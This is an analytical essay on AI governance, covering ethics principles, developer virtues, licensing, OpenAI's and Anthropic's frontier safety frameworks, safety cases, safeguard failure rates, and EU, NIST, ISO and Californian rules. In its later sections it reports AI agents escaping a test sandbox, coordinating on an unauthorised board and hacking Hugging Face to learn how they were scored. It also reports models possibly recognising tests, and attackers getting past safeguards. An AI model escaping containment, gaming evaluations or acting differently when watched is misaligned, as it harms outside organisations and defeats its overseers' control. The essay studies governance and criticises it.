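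Principles can also give employees and outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Raji and colleagues built their internal audit on this idea, and Meta's critics could at least quote its promise of control when they complained about the button. The best-known employee protest is a less convincing example. In 2018 Google's staff objected to a Pentagon contract and the company decided not to renew it, but Google had not yet published its AI principles.

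Law seems to direct developers' attention more strongly than principles do. Four of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed asked practitioners to rank ethical concerns, and privacy, which already had strong legal protection, came first in all four. A global survey that Sadek and colleagues cite found that practitioners prioritized privacy and cybersecurity in twelve very different uses of AI, even though the main danger almost certainly differed among them. Voluntary principles still have some influence. Australian practitioners told researchers that their government's AI ethics principles had made them aware of issues such as fairness and people's ability to contest a decision. This is a modest reason for a government that isn't ready to legislate to publish principles, provided that it doesn't treat them as sufficient.

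### Hagendorff's proposal to cultivate virtues

If developers don't follow rules, developing their character may be an alternative. Hagendorff groups the usual principles under four virtues: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. A just developer would want to avoid discrimination even if no guideline required it, and an honest one would admit a model's faults. He adds two virtues that help people act on the first four. Prudence is the ability to recognise one's own biases, such as a tendency to blame others for mistakes. Fortitude is the courage to speak up against colleagues and managers.

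He thinks organisations can teach these virtues. Staff would learn about common psychological biases, commit publicly to ethical goals and discuss difficult cases together. Managers would set an example and reduce time pressure, since tired or rushed people make worse moral decisions. He distrusts simple rewards and punishments because employees may learn to game them, or may treat a fine as a price worth paying.

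Some of this is sensible, especially the advice about time pressure, but Hagendorff does not test the programme, and some of his own evidence counts against it. He cites research showing that professors of ethics behave no better than other academics, which is discouraging for any plan that begins with teaching. He also accepts that money makes people's decisions less ethical and that a company's financial obligations can override virtue. Fortitude is supposed to counteract this, but an employee would have to risk her job each time her conscience conflicted with the company's revenue. A year earlier, Mittelstadt had objected to making the public depend on developers' personal convictions and warned that focusing on unethical individuals diverts attention from unethical organisations and business models.

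Developers of good character would still lack the necessary knowledge. A just developer would have to choose among six definitions of fairness. The developers of the American health-risk tool were concerned about bias, but they built it to predict cost.

Mittelstadt would prefer to license the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. An engineer whose manager told her to hide a fault could then answer that she would lose the right to practise if she did, and anyone the company hired to replace her would face the same risk. He admits that licensing such a varied group would be difficult, and that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress.

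## Whether frontier safety frameworks, standards and laws fill the gaps

Licensing would make individual engineers answerable for what they build. Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have instead published company-wide safety policies. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with such a policy had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12 by November.

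OpenAI and Anthropic build their safety policies around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. These thresholds determine when to add safeguards, but someone still has to specify what harm the safeguards should prevent and how to tell whether they work.

### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and a combined area for biology and chemistry. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This definition is more specific than anything in Leslie's guide.

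The definition also excludes many dangers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The American health-risk tool would not qualify, because discrimination in medicine is not new. A danger that nobody knows how to measure would not qualify either.

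For cybersecurity, the highest threshold is called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The company uses its own evaluations and expert opinion to decide whether a model has reached this level, and it can act before it is certain. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had designated Critical, which obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards.

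OpenAI makes these decisions itself. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group may review them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The framework puts figures on the disaster to be prevented but is much less definite about the safeguards. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it had strengthened the requirements for "sufficiently" minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strong, because the word "sufficiently" leaves the standard to whoever is deciding.

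Even so, thresholds seem to change what companies do, while the evidence does not show that ethical principles do. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues rely on the developers' own reports for this, which are evidence that the companies acted but not that the safeguards worked.

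### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons capability, for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for automated research. The automated research threshold shows how hard it is to write one that someone can check. A model crosses it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost.

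The threshold can also be met if the rate of AI progress doubles. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and improved methods make that power three times as effective, so effective computing power grows ninefold a year. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, making the growth 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic would compare the new rate with the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further.

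In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress would not meet this part of the definition, even if AI were doing so much of the research that progress would have collapsed without it. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it also means a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting this part of the definition. The separate threshold for sabotage is meant to address some of the danger from that dependence.

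Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like.

Once Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, it must obtain an outside review of its Risk Report, a published assessment of its models' dangers, if the public version omits important information. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more ambitious. Under them, a developer should make a "strong argument" that using its model does not make anyone, including a hostile government or the developer's own chief executive, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

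The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development may continue. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now requires a delay in two situations:

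- Anthropic has built or is about to build a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

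Neither covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic had such a race in mind when it rewrote the policy, and the policy does not require Anthropic to stop in one.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that the policy was always open to revision and that Anthropic had warned it might change it if other developers did not make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

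The old promise was therefore weaker than it looked. But a lift maker can't leave out door locks just because a rival has, since an inspector can shut them both down. Anthropic similarly says that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

Anthropic says it may also pause when the policy does not require it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. Eleven days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026)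 relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. A voluntary pause can do as much good as a required one while it lasts, but the company can end it at any time.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Thresholds specify when to act, and the main proposal for showing that the action was enough is the safety case, an assurance case whose top-level claim is about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. In those industries, a safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

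Anthropic has moved from fixed rules towards arguments of this kind. The first version of its policy required, for example, a sixfold safety margin between the models it had tested and the danger level. The second replaced several of these rules with general requirements, and the third stopped listing the controls that future models would need. Anthropic found that specific tests went out of date and that a fixed list was too rigid. This is a fair point, since analysts using STPA also have to repeat their work when a system changes.

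However, the change made breaches harder to identify. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The late evaluations were a clear breach because the policy had set a deadline. Whether a developer has made a "strong argument" is less clear-cut, and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

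Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. The part on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four others, two of which conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

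Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. But the report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, that could undermine more than one piece of evidence at once. The report's format lets critics see which parts of the argument this would weaken. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

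Some parts of a safety case can have a clear pass mark. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal for testing the filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's method for getting past the filters had to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The company could have failed to meet this goal, although it judged the result itself, and matching or beating the outsiders does not show how many weaknesses both sides missed.

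In November, OpenAI said that it too had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release. It says these requirements slow its releases.

### Missing risk models and weak evidence

A safety case needs a risk model, which sets out the steps from a capability to a disaster and how likely each step is. Suppose ten groups a year try to use an AI model to make a biological weapon, the safeguards fail against half of them, and one in 100 of the groups that get through carries out an attack. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If one in ten of the groups that get through carries out an attack, the expected rate rises to one every two years. These figures are invented, but developers have little better to use. Without better estimates, a company can specify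 the harm it must prevent, such as thousands of deaths, but can't say how good its safeguards need to be.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. One reason is that a frontier model's abilities depend on the instructions, tools and other software that people combine with it. The paper separates problems on which scientists disagree from problems with an agreed solution that companies have not carried out. This distinction is useful to critics because better guidelines could help with the second kind of problem but not much with the first.

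There is more evidence about the safeguards, and it is not reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers who use specially written inputs to get past a model's safeguards succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and did not depend on the others, then:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

This gives a p of about 0.07, so a safeguard could stop 93 per cent of single attempts and still fail against half of the attackers who kept trying.

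Developers respond with "defence in depth", using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. With two independent safeguards of this quality, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a disguised request that gets past a model may also get past the filter that checks its answers. Bengio and colleagues say that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, partly because models change too quickly for anyone to test them under realistic conditions.

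### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

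OpenAI's framework had not included this outcome. A break-in at another company is far below its definition of severe harm, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is also much higher, covering actions that irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic had the same gap in practice, disclosing later that month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

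The frameworks had considered the general danger. The critique of OpenAI's 2025 framework praises it for covering misaligned models that a company uses internally, and Leslie's 2019 guide comes close by warning of systems that earn their reward in harmful ways. But neither document includes a rule for this kind of test.

The sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a model away from outside systems, should have prevented the attack. A hazard analysis of the test could have started with a simple loss, that an agent enters or damages someone else's computer. The hazard is that an agent with hacking skills has a route out of the sandbox, and the constraint is that no such route may exist. Engineers could have tested the constraint by trying to get out. Although this analysis is easy to write in hindsight, an escape is one of the first things to worry about in a test of hacking.

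Similarly, OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the sandbox. It also monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools, because it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Containment is still difficult. In September, two months after the attack, another agent reached a public chatbot from inside a training task, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models.

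### Standards and laws

A company can change a framework it wrote itself, so outside rules might do better. NIST, the American standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind. Users establish what a system is for and whom it may affect, measure the risks, and decide whether to go ahead. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

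ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor can certify that a company assesses its risks, assigns responsibility and keeps checking its work. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a well-run company could hold one and still sell a dangerous model. Ziosi and colleagues add that the standard mainly addresses narrow-purpose systems and largely predates concern about frontier models.

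The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of high-risk systems will have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. They will also have to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. Leslie never asks a team to set such a threshold. Developers will still choose the number, but a regulator will be able to ask why the hospital's cancer test may miss two cases in 100 rather than one. These duties, like the Act's rules on data, start to apply in December 2027.

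Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties. A 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to meet them. It lists four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must model how each could lead to harm, define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and not proceed if a model exceeds it.

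California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives the most exact definition of an outcome. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of a specified kind. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks and to follow it.

| Instrument | Outcomes it states | Methods it prescribes | Who can enforce it |
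|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm, with figures | Capability tests and safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophes, mostly without figures | Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Anthropic |
| NIST framework | None; each organisation sets its own tolerance | A general process | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | A management process | Certifiers, for companies that want a certificate |
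| EU duties for high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or rights; the developer sets the thresholds | Risk management and testing | National authorities, once the duties apply |
| EU duties and code for general-purpose models | Four kinds of risk; the developer sets the acceptable level | Risk modelling, evaluation and safeguards | European Commission, for the duties in the Act |
| California's frontier AI law | Catastrophic risk, with figures | The developer's own published framework | The state's attorney general |

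None of the seven combines an exact outcome, a specified method and an outside enforcer. California comes close, but it enforces whatever method the developer has written down, which gives the developer a reason to write down less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework would still cover internal practices that the law does not require. Calvin accuses Anthropic of starting this trend with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use.

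The Hugging Face attack began during internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May applies to the company's released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The attack arguably fits that description, but it caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so even a regulator with full powers might have had little to enforce until the agents were inside someone else's systems.

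Both companies now want common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Scripps News reports that Amodei wants the assessments to cover models used only inside a company, which would close the gap the attack exposed.

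OpenAI made its own proposal within hours. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

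A regulator could check a perplexity score more easily than a judgement about whether a model could replace a company's researchers. But the score is an even less direct measure of any undesired outcome, because it doesn't indicate what the model might do to anyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous while its score stayed the same. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.
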